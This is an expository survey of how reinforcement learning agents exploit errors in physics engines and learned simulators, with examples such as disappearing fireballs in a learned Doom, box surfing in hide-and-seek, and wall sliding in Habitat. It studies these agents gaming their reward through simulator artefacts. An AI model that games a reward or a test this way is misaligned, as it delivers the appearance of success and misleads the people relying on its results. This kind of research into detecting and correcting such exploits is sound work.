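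The habit might do little harm in reality. If the exploit doesn't exist there and the test gives the right answer, the robot earns 9 instead of 10. But if a real floor happens to produce the response the policy associates with the exploit, the robot will try the exploit and earn nothing. This risk would be hidden in the average score from the randomised simulator, because 11 is better than 10, but visible in the separate scores, because the policy earns 29 in a tenth of the draws and 9 in the rest.

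As with the hopping robot, scoring a policy by its worst draws instead of its average removes the advantage of testing first. In the worst nine tenths of draws, testing first earns 9 and honest walking earns 10. EPOpt, a method Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, emphasises difficult draws in this way but gives up some performance under normal conditions.

These payoffs are invented. The robot experiments show that policies with memory adapt better to hidden parameters, which is the ability a policy needs to find exploits using its memory, but they do not establish that a policy has done so.

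### The bias from a finite number of draws

The payoffs above are averages over all possible draws, but training only uses some of them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that this makes the best policy look better than it is. Let Jₙ(π) be a policy's average reward over n random draws. The simulation optimisation bias is

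E[max Jₙ(π)] − max J(π)

where each maximum is over all policies. The bias is never negative. On any set of draws, the policy that scores best there scores at least as much as the policy that is truly best overall. This remains true after averaging over all possible sets.

The walking robot without memory illustrates this. If p is 0.2, the exploit is worth 6 on average and walking is worth 10. With three draws, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the exploit works in at least two and so looks better than walking. The average score of the apparent winner is 11.1, but no memoryless policy in the example is worth more than 10, so the bias is 1.1. When the exploit wins, the researchers get a policy worth 6 and believe it is worth at least 20. With 30 draws, the exploit wins less than 3 per cent of the time.

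Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias does not grow, on average, as the number of draws increases. They use this result in a training method with a stopping rule. The method trains a candidate policy on one set of draws, then trains several reference policies on new sets, starting from the candidate. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on that reference policy's draws. If the reference policies do much better, the candidate has adapted too closely to its own draws, and the method starts again with more draws. It stops when a statistical upper bound on the difference falls below a limit the user sets.

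Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single, unvaried simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained across randomised simulators mostly succeeded. Muratore and colleagues also changed one simulated parameter at a time, such as the ball's mass or the delay before an action. Such tests show where a policy begins to fail, which an average over all parameters hides.

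Large training runs probably suffer little from this bias. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million samples in episodes of 100 steps, or roughly a million draws. But the guarantee applies only to new draws from the same distribution. As Muratore and colleagues acknowledge, their method assumes that the real system lies within the range of the randomised simulators, and nobody can be sure that it does.

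### Errors that every draw shares

As with the hopping robot, varying an engine's parameters does not remove an error in its method of calculation. In the simplest case, one can write the simulated next state as

next state = f(s, a, μ) + e(s, a)

where s is the current state, a the action, f the correct physics for parameters μ, and e an error that does not depend on μ. More draws of μ do not make e any smaller. If an exploit relies on e, it works in every draw. In the walking example p is then 1, and even a policy without memory will use the exploit.

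Some errors change with the parameters but never disappear. For example, some engines leave a gap under a sliding box that grows with the friction coefficient. With a 2-millisecond step, a speed of 1 metre per second and the friction range that Peng and colleagues used for their puck, the gap would vary between 0.2 and 10 millimetres, so the box would float for every friction value drawn.

Varying the delay between the policy's decisions, as Peng and colleagues did, doesn't help here either, because the engine's own time step stayed at 2 milliseconds. Similarly, a training run that randomised where the can rests in the basket would still contain the false overlaps that Zhou and colleagues found in PhysX.

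The random disturbances in OpenAI's simulator may help, because they can disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing. But they don't remove the underlying error, and an exploit that tolerates some disturbance would still work. Using a second engine is one way to make a shared error vary.

### Moving policies between engines

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies in one engine and ran them in another. They used versions of five standard tasks in MuJoCo, Bullet and ODE, plus a version of one task with its equations of motion written directly into OpenAI's Gym software. For each combination of task, engine and learning algorithm, they trained 100 policies that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. They ran each policy 100 times in every available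 version of its task.

The table gives average scores for three balancing tasks, with one learning algorithm per task. The maximum score for the cart-pole and the single pendulum is 200.

| Task | Trained in | Score there | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | ODE | 195 | Gym 118, Bullet 23 |
| Cart-pole | Bullet | 195 | Gym 26, ODE 13 |
| Single pendulum | MuJoCo | 199 | Bullet 112 |
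| Single pendulum | Bullet | 182 | MuJoCo 2 |
| Double pendulum | MuJoCo | 1,709 | Bullet 1,141 |
| Double pendulum | Bullet | 1,855 | MuJoCo 95 |

Policies trained in MuJoCo kept more than half of their score when run in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from.

The experiment cannot show that the policies failed because they had learned Bullet's errors, since the versions of a task were separate pieces of software and could differ in more than their engines. In the Bullet version of Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, most of the observed variables carry no information, which would disrupt a policy moved to any other version. The contact errors that cause so much trouble elsewhere are an unlikely explanation for the cart-pole results, because a pole on a hinge doesn't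 need to touch anything. Differences in masses, motor strength or the scale of the actions could be enough to explain them.

Some of the successes are weak too. The researchers did not tune the learning algorithms, and several policies learned little in training. One group of Ant policies scored 138 in MuJoCo, where it had trained, and 448 in Bullet, a difference that reflects how the two versions award points more than what the policies had learned.

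The cart-pole policies trained in ODE scored close to 195 there whatever the random seed, with a standard deviation of about 10. In Gym the standard deviation was 66. Some of these policies transferred almost perfectly and others did badly, although they had the same training and nearly the same final training score. The researchers could not have predicted from the training scores which policies would work elsewhere.

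A cleaner test would match the masses, motors, sensors and rewards of the two versions before changing the engine. Researchers could also train policies in several engines. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro cite a study of robot grasping by Jack Collins and colleagues (2018), whose results suggest that combining engines within one simulation can reduce the reality gap. If an exploit works in only one of four equally common engines, p falls from 1 to 0.25. In the walking example, this is low enough to discourage a policy without memory from using the exploit, but not a policy that can test which engine it is in. An approximation that all four engines share would remain in every draw.

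### Correcting the simulator from real data

The alternative is to fit the simulator to the real system. In the basic version, called system identification, engineers record a robot's movements, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust masses, friction and other parameters until the two agree. Tobin and colleagues object that this is slow and error-prone, and that even a well-fitted simulator leaves out effects such as wear, bending parts and play in the gears. Adjusting parameters can only compensate indirectly for effects the simulator has no equations for.

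*Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) describes a more flexible method called SimGAN. It keeps the engine's equations but uses a neural network to vary the normally fixed contact and motor parameters according to what the robot is doing. A simulated motor can then become weaker at high speed, or a hard floor can behave like a mattress. A second network learns to distinguish recorded movements from simulated ones, and the first earns reward when the second classifies simulated movements as recorded. The robot's policy then trains further in the corrected simulator.

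With less than ten minutes of recorded movement, this produced much better walking on a soft floor. It also outperformed domain randomisation and further training in the new conditions for a four-legged robot on soft ground, with weakened motors or with a heavier body. But Jiang and Tan had limited access to real robots in 2020, so the "real world" in these tests was a second simulator with altered properties. The tests therefore show that the method can correct the kinds of differences they introduced, but not how well it would correct the errors that separate an engine from reality. If both simulators shared such an error, the correction would have left it in place.

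Jiang and Tan expect the remaining physics equations to keep the simulator consistent with laws such as conservation of energy. However, the engine's method of solving those equations can cause energy drift and false contacts. A learned friction value could offset some of these errors in the recorded movements, but they might return under a policy that moves differently.

A third approach keeps the randomisation and uses real data to choose the ranges. An early example is *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), by Chebotar and colleagues. Muratore and colleagues list swinging a peg into a hole and opening a drawer among the tasks it made possible on real robots. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), the method changes the distribution of simulators step by step so that the policy behaves similarly in simulation and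 in reality. This avoids much of the manual tuning, but someone still has to choose the starting distribution and collect data on the robot.

The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a version with two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy on the current distribution of simulators, and the outer search looks for the distribution whose policy earns the most reward on the real system. The review warns that if the outer search maximised simulated reward instead, it could choose parameters that simply make the task easier. In the walking example, it would choose parameters that let the exploit work.

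Domain randomisation is the better choice when real data are expensive or the real system keeps changing, because a simulator fitted closely to one robot describes it only as it was when the data were recorded. Even a randomised policy can go out of date quickly. The 2018 policy for OpenAI's robot hand averaged 18.8 orientations in a row in the original tests, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again in 2019. They attributed the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulation.

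Correcting the simulator with real recordings works better than randomisation for errors that every randomised simulator shares, because a recording can reveal an error that nobody thought to randomise. But recordings reveal only errors that affect the recorded movements. Recordings of ordinary hops would not reveal the error that lets the hopping robot gain energy by vibrating its leg, so a simulator fitted to them could still reward the vibration. Researchers would have to run the newly trained policy on the real robot, record the failure and correct the simulator again.

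## From 2018: agents trained inside learned simulators

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of a real or simulated system to predict what happens next. Researchers use one when the equations are hard to write or slow to solve, such as those for folding a T-shirt. An agent trained inside such a network can learn the network's mistakes, just as it can learn a physics engine's errors. But a physics engine applies the same equations everywhere, while a learned simulator relies only on its recordings. In situations the recordings rarely cover, it can predict that a box will jump across a table.

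### How a prediction becomes a training environment

The survey *World Models*, by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes such a network as taking the current state and an action and estimating the probabilities of the next state, observation and reward. To train a policy with it, researchers start from a recorded observation. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next observation, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. This imagined episode is called a rollout. Often a separate network computes the reward from the predicted images.

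Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give two reasons why errors grow during a rollout. First, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small mistake in an early prediction affects every later one. In their simulator, a standard measure of the visual difference between predicted and recorded frames almost doubled when the rollout grew from 128 to 512 frames. Second, training changes the policy, which then takes actions that are rare in the recordings.

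The search for high reward makes this worse. Suppose a planner compares 500 familiar plans with 500 unfamiliar ones. Each familiar plan is worth 10, and the errors in its predicted score have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unfamiliar plan is worth 5, and the standard deviation is 3 because the recordings contain little like it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest prediction is about 11.5 among the familiar plans and 14.1 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, which is worth half as much as a familiar one. If it compared only one plan of each kind, it would make this mistake about 5 per cent of the time. A more thorough search thus makes the planner more likely to choose a plan because of a prediction error. Theorists have since studied more generally when an agent can exploit a wrong simulator.

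### The fireballs that never formed

The best-known case is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The agent had three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A second network, which had a memory, used this list and the agent's action to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. The third part, the controller, was a linear formula that chose an action based on the compressed frame and the second network's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks on recordings of random play, then evolved the controller using only the second network's predictions in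 place of the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. Even when a fireball started to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching situations far from the training data, where the predictions are wrong. The design also made exploits easier to find because the controller could read the second network's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

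To fix this, they made the learned game more random. The second network outputs a range of possible next frames with probabilities, and the simulator draws one of them. At a low setting of a parameter called the temperature, the simulator almost always picks the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely outcomes more often. Fireballs then move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

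| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did no better in the real one than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored higher in the real game than in the learned one and beat the best previously published result of 820. It did so even though the simulator could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room.

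The low-temperature failures may not all be exploits. If the network gives a new fireball a small probability, a low temperature makes fireballs rarer still, and the agent gets little practice at dodging them. Raising the temperature restores rare events and disrupts exploits, but too much randomness hurts performance, as it did with the Khepera robot in 1995. The score in the learned game can't be used to choose the temperature, because it was highest at the setting that worked worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

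### Grasps that succeeded only in the simulator

By 2026, researchers were training robot policies in much larger learned simulators, which often predict camera video. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The simulator, a network with 1.4 billion parameters, had initially learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot. In one rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. One plausible explanation is that a hand in a lifting pose usually held the box in the recordings, so the network learned to predict the two together.

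A planner can exploit the same kind of error without learning a fixed policy. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) built a planner called RP1 that proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome and repeatedly revises the sequence using a learned rule. In failed episodes of a task where a robot arm moves a cube, they found that one of their two learned simulators predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. A better search cannot solve this, because those plans already look good under the simulator's predictions.

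Jiang and colleagues found similar false successes while training vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their simulator could show a successful grasp even though the same actions failed when the robot carried them out. During training, the success rate in the learned simulator sometimes kept rising while the rate in the test environment lagged.

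The arm-and-cube task is simulated, and so is LIBERO, the benchmark Jiang and colleagues used for most of their tests. As in the SimGAN tests, a physics engine produces the "true" outcomes, so even a perfect learned simulator would reproduce the engine's artefacts.

### Shorter rollouts and later starts

The simplest way to limit accumulated error is to end rollouts early. Amigo and colleagues trained their policies in rollouts of 64 steps, each starting from a moment in the recordings. Another network estimated the reward that would follow after a rollout ended. In one task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal, and its successful real-world runs averaged 177 steps. A policy can therefore learn a task longer than its training rollouts, provided the recordings contain suitable starting points.

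Jiang and colleagues chose the starting points more deliberately, by estimating when the original policy usually got close to failing in each task. If a robot drops objects near the end of a task, a model that starts from the beginning must predict the whole approach correctly before it reaches the drop. Some rollouts therefore started at the estimated moment, with four recorded frames from just before it and the first frame of the episode as a fixed reference for the scene.

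The table shows what this contributed. Each figure is the success rate averaged over two groups of LIBERO tasks. The policy succeeded on these tasks 50 per cent of the time before training in the simulator.

| Recordings used to train the simulator | Rollouts start | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | Some near failure points | 75.8 |
| 2,500 from the original policy | Some near failure points | 77.5 |
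| 1,500 original, 1,000 from the improved policy | At the beginning only | 79.7 |
| 1,500 original, 1,000 from the improved policy | Some near failure points | 82.5 |

Starting rollouts near failure points added a modest 2.8 percentage points. This reduces the errors that build up before the critical moment but does not correct an error in how the simulator predicts that moment. If the simulator predicts that a missed grasp will pick up the cube, a rollout that starts just before the grasp will still end in a false success.

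### Discounting doubtful predictions

Researchers can also try to detect when the simulator's predictions are unreliable. One common method is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same recordings, starting from different random values. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. When the predictions differ, researchers can stop the rollout or subtract a penalty from the reward.

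In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose the planner subtracts twice the typical error from each prediction. The best unfamiliar plan then falls from about 14.1 to 8.1 and the best familiar one from 11.5 to 10.5, so the planner chooses correctly. But this works only if the disagreement is as large as the error. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and if every network in the ensemble predicts the magic grasp, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

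Amigo and colleagues measured something similar within single networks by drawing eight predictions for each episode and comparing their spread with their error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.67 for the large simulator and 0.28 for a smaller one, which they call "confidently wrong". If the penalty in the example reflected only 28 per cent of the true error, the best unfamiliar plan would score about 12.4, compared with 11.2 for the best familiar one, and the planner would choose the wrong plan again. Ha and Schmidhuber note that models which estimate their own uncertainty help but do not fully solve the problem.

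Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to judge the predictions. First, they had a simulator predict short video clips from recorded actions. They scored each clip mainly on how well its objects, depth and motion matched what the camera had actually recorded, with image quality as a further component. The judging network then learned to estimate this score from the predicted clip, its actions and two reference images, so it can work in rollouts that have no real recording to compare with. During policy training, the reward R becomes

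new R = (1 − αH)·R

where H is the estimated unreliability, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

People had labelled 50 clips as false or sound. Across all possible pairs of one false and one sound clip, the judging network gave the false clip the worse score about 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The false clips in this small sample tended to look better, so sharp and realistic video is no evidence that the simulated physics is right.

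The effect on the robot policies was smaller. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 60.9 to 63.7 per cent. One group improved by 8 points, while another fell by 2.4 points with the same setting of α and improved only with a stronger penalty. On a real humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a version of WoVR and 27 before this training. There were too few trials to separate the methods reliably.

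The formula can also reward exploits. With α at 0.3, the value that worked best for two of the three groups, a completely false success keeps 70 per cent of its reward. An exploit that always works in the simulator would therefore earn more than a legitimate strategy that succeeds less than 70 per cent of the time. A larger α would remove this advantage but would also discard useful rollouts with minor errors. And since the judging network learned from recordings too, a policy could move into situations where the network's scores are also wrong.

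### Running the exploit on the real robot

A more direct remedy, which the hopping robot would also need, is to run the exploiting policy in reality, record the failure and correct the simulator. Researchers correct a learned simulator by training its network further on the new recordings, and then they train the policy again. For example, when the humanoid's hand makes a lifting pose far from the box, the new recordings show that the box doesn't move.

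Amigo and colleagues repeated this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of extra recordings. They show examples in which the box no longer moves by itself in the updated simulator. They also had people explore the learned simulators through virtual-reality headsets to find where the predictions were poor, then collected more data there.

The final policy grasped and lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. A policy trained in the same simulator with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded once. PPO also learned less well inside the simulator, so its failures with the real box aren't evidence that exploits remained. Patching the simulator was therefore not enough to produce a good policy. The tests did not compare policies from before and after the patching, so they don't show how much the patching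 contributed to the final policy's success.

Sommer and Schilling did make that comparison. Doing nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of the cube episodes, so they rescaled the results to set that rate at 0 and perfect success at 100. After they retrained one simulator and its planner on the planner's own attempts, the score rose from 83.4 to 88.6, and false grasps became much rarer. With the other simulator, two rounds of retraining raised the score from 66.6 to 84.8. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that it is unclear when exploits return.

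Experiments with WoVR suggest that these gains depend more on the source of the added data than on its amount. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, while adding the same number from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The improved policy's recordings covered situations that the original policy rarely reached. On real hardware, the full WoVR method raised average success from 51 to 80 per cent on one robot arm and from 16 to 29 per cent on a less precise one.

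The loop can only correct simulator errors that a policy has already exploited. Each correction changes the simulator, and the next policy may exploit an error that the previous one did not. The loop also requires someone to run a policy on real equipment when they suspect that it doesn't work. This is acceptable for a robot reaching toward a box but could be dangerous for a car or a heavy machine.

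### Large generated worlds

Simulators trained on much more video should leave fewer situations unfamiliar. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, cite Genie, a model that learned interactive environments from unlabelled video, and Dreamer 4, which uses imagined trajectories for planning and control. They point out that such video often doesn't record the actions taken or the underlying physical state. A clip of someone lifting a suitcase, for example, doesn't show how heavy it is or how hard the person pulled, and an agent learning to lift things needs a simulator that gets both right.

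The robot experiments by Amigo and colleagues give some evidence of what a better simulator achieves, because their large simulator uses an architecture based on Dreamer 4. Policies trained with it succeeded in 9 of 10 real attempts at pushing the cube and 8 of 10 at lifting the box. Policies trained entirely in the smaller simulator, which made cubes appear from nowhere, failed every time on both tasks. The large simulator made fewer crude errors, but it was the one in which the box teleported into the humanoid's hand, and policies trained with it found exploits that researchers had to correct with real recordings.

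Wu and colleagues distinguish two easily confused properties of generated video: smooth change from one frame to the next, and consistency in the world the frames depict. A video can have the first without the second, as when a box glides smoothly toward a hand that never touches it. Consistency matters more for training an agent, and measuring it requires checking the depicted motion, for example whether it conserves momentum.

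## From 2019: agents trained on many tasks in one engine

Open-ended training gives an agent thousands or millions of different tasks, in the hope that it will learn skills that work in all of them. But if all the tasks run in one physics engine, they share its errors.

### What variety can remove

One can divide an agent's score on a task x into two parts:

score(x) = G(x) + A(x)

An agent's score on a task is G + A, where G is what the same policy would earn under correct physics and A is what an engine artefact adds or takes away. Training raises the average score over the training tasks, and a rise in A counts as much as a rise in G. Researchers compare this average with the agent's average on held-out tasks. If the artefact changes the average score by the same amount in both sets of tasks, A cancels out of the comparison.

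The argument for training on varied tasks is that most exploits are narrow. A trick that needs a ramp at an exact angle in a particular corner helps in few tasks, while walking around obstacles helps in nearly all of them. A network with limited capacity and limited practice should therefore learn general physical skills rather than such tricks.

This is only partly right, because an agent usually sees the room and receives the goal, so it can use a trick where it works and behave normally elsewhere. Rare tricks are harder to learn because the agent gets less practice at them. In 700,000 different games, a trick that works in one game in a thousand would be available in about 700. A trick that works in one game in ten million would probably never come up. Training on varied tasks therefore favours behaviours that earn reward in many of them, and a trick that is possible only in the engine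 can do that as easily as a real skill.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. An episode lasted 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team scored.

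Each team had one to three agents. The program scattered three to nine boxes and two ramps among randomly generated walls and rooms. Agents could move around, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that only their own team could unlock it. They were not directly rewarded for using objects.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built anything.

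The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers called this strategy box surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

These agents can push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move both at once. This violates conservation of momentum, because a person who tried it would push the box backward with their feet as hard as they pushed themselves forward. The error was in how the researchers had defined the agent in the engine, so it was present in every randomly generated room.

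The hiders had found a different loophole in early versions of the game, which had no outer boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and back away from the seekers forever, holding it in front of them, though Baker and colleagues say the hiders used boxes. This trick needs no error in the physics, since a person with a light screen on an endless plain could do the same. The researchers put walls around the play area and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

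The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could not get it back. This exploit did come from the engine's handling of contact. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so a hard, steady push can hold a ramp partly inside a wall. The ramp probably went in so far that the shortest way out was on the other side. The technology site Packt Hub's summary of the experiment lists a similar trick for the seekers, who ran at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle and launched themselves upward.

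The researchers left box surfing in the game, and competition only partly suppressed it, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box. The artefact also shaped what hiders learned, even if they never surfed themselves. Locking every box would waste much of their preparation time in a world where nobody can ride a box.

### Did variety help or hurt?

Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety in training and counted how many of the six stages of strategy appeared. Box surfing is the fifth stage.

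| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

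Surfing appeared only in games with random walls, so this kind of variety did not prevent it. But the table does not prove that variety caused it, because the researchers removed the walls instead of fixing them in one place, which changed the game as well as reducing variety. Surfing also depends on earlier strategies, since seekers have no reason to ride a box until hiders build shelters and lock away the ramps.

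There is mixed evidence that this training produced general physical skills. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks that used the same engine and objects, such as placing boxes on marked sites or remembering where boxes had gone. After further training on each task, agents with hide-and-seek experience did slightly better on three of the five than agents that started from scratch or had trained only to explore. On the tasks that involved moving boxes, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. The researchers expect more diverse environments to produce skills that transfer better, but OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

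### Sliding along walls in scanned buildings

A simpler artefact affected agents navigating buildings. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained agents in Habitat, a simulator that loads 3D scans of real interiors. The agent receives camera images and the distance and direction to its goal. It can turn, step 25 centimetres forward or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Each agent trained for 500 million steps across 72 scanned environments.

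When an agent walked into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smoother for human players. Under the usual rule, a character that hits a wall at 45 degrees keeps the part of its motion along the wall, or about 18 centimetres of a 25-centimetre step. The agents learned to cut corners by pushing against obstacles and sliding around them, whereas a real robot with bump sensors stops when it touches a wall. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes appeared shorter than any possible route.

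Sliding works in any building with walls, so adding more buildings would not have made it less useful. To measure how much sliding distorted the results, the researchers scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles and ran nine trained models both in the scan and on a real wheeled robot. Each model made three trials on each of five routes in each of three obstacle arrangements, for a total of 405 runs in simulation and 405 in reality.

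They scored each model by its success rate and by a measure called SPL, which also takes the length of the route into account:

SPL = average of S·L / max(P, L)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the route the agent took. A successful agent that travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

The researchers then calculated the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models, then

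SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

An SRCC of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores are almost no help in predicting the real ones. A simulator can have an SRCC of 1 without matching the real scores, for example if it overrates every model by the same amount.

The table compares the original settings of a 2019 Habitat competition with the same settings except that sliding is turned off. The models did not change.

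| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, all but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely. That left little variation in the simulated scores to correlate with the real ones. Turning sliding off made the simulated test harder and spread the scores out. The direction of the change is convincing, but nine models are too few to establish its exact size. If they are treated as a random draw from a larger group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower success correlation and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher one.

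### The same buildings with sliding switched off

The published scores also allow a more direct check on the argument about held-out tasks. Three of the nine models had trained with sliding on and six with it off. The researchers tested all nine in the scanned room, on the real robot, and in a separate validation set of scanned buildings. The table gives the average SPL of each group.

| Where the models ran | 3 models trained with sliding | 6 models trained without |
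|---|---|---|
| Validation buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Validation buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Scanned room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Scanned room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real room | 0.61 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the two groups perform equally well in the validation buildings. When sliding is turned off, the models trained with it lose 0.27, while those trained without it lose 0.17. If the version without sliding is taken as the correct physics, these losses are the averages of A in the formula above. Even the models trained without sliding benefited from it, because it makes clumsy steering less harmful, so only the additional 0.10 lost by the other group suggests a learned dependence.

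This comparison is flawed because the three models that trained with sliding also trained without motor noise, while the other six trained with noise. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, yet these three models did slightly better on the real robot than the other six. The room may have been too easy to expose the problem. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that the room had large boxes as obstacles, an even floor and no doors. Kadian and colleagues advise against using the room to measure navigation performance.

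There is also good evidence that varied training teaches real skills. The model that did best on the robot used a depth camera and had trained with noise and without sliding. It had an SPL of 0.74 in a room it had never seen. The researchers also wrote a program that had a complete map, headed straight for the goal and followed any wall in its way. In the validation buildings without sliding, this program scored 0.46, while a learned model with only a depth camera scored 0.59. Agents trained in many buildings can therefore learn both to navigate and to rely on an artefact.

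Testing in a second simulator might not have exposed the sliding. Kadian and colleagues report that sliding was also the default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in other simulators built on game engines.

### XLand and its successors

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, went much further in varying the tasks. Their environment, XLand, builds each task from three parts:

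- The world is a landscape assembled from ready-made tiles, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in different sizes and colours.
- The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or seeing an opponent. A goal can combine several relations, negate them or offer alternatives.
- The co-players are other agents, which may compete or cooperate.

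Hide-and-seek takes only two goals in this system: one player must see the other, and the other must not be seen. The training program keeps generating new tasks based on how well the agents are doing. Each new generation of agents learns partly by imitating the previous one. Stooke and colleagues found that training on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce an agent that did well across the whole range.

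The final agent earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve. Earning some reward is easier than playing well, because an agent is rewarded for every moment in which its goal is met. One agent played Capture the Flag reasonably well, although the game was not among the 700,000 it had trained on. With about 30 minutes of further training, agents often improved greatly on a new task that an untrained agent failed to learn at all. These results are strong evidence that training on varied goals and layouts produces behaviour that carries over to new ones.

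Stooke and colleagues deliberately keep the controls, the way players move and the physical properties of objects consistent across tasks, because an agent needs some regularity to learn from. In their formal description, a task specifies the world, the goals and the co-players, while one physics engine computes the next state in every task. A held-out task can therefore change the world, goals and co-players but not the engine, so results on held-out tasks don't show whether an agent's skills depend on that engine.

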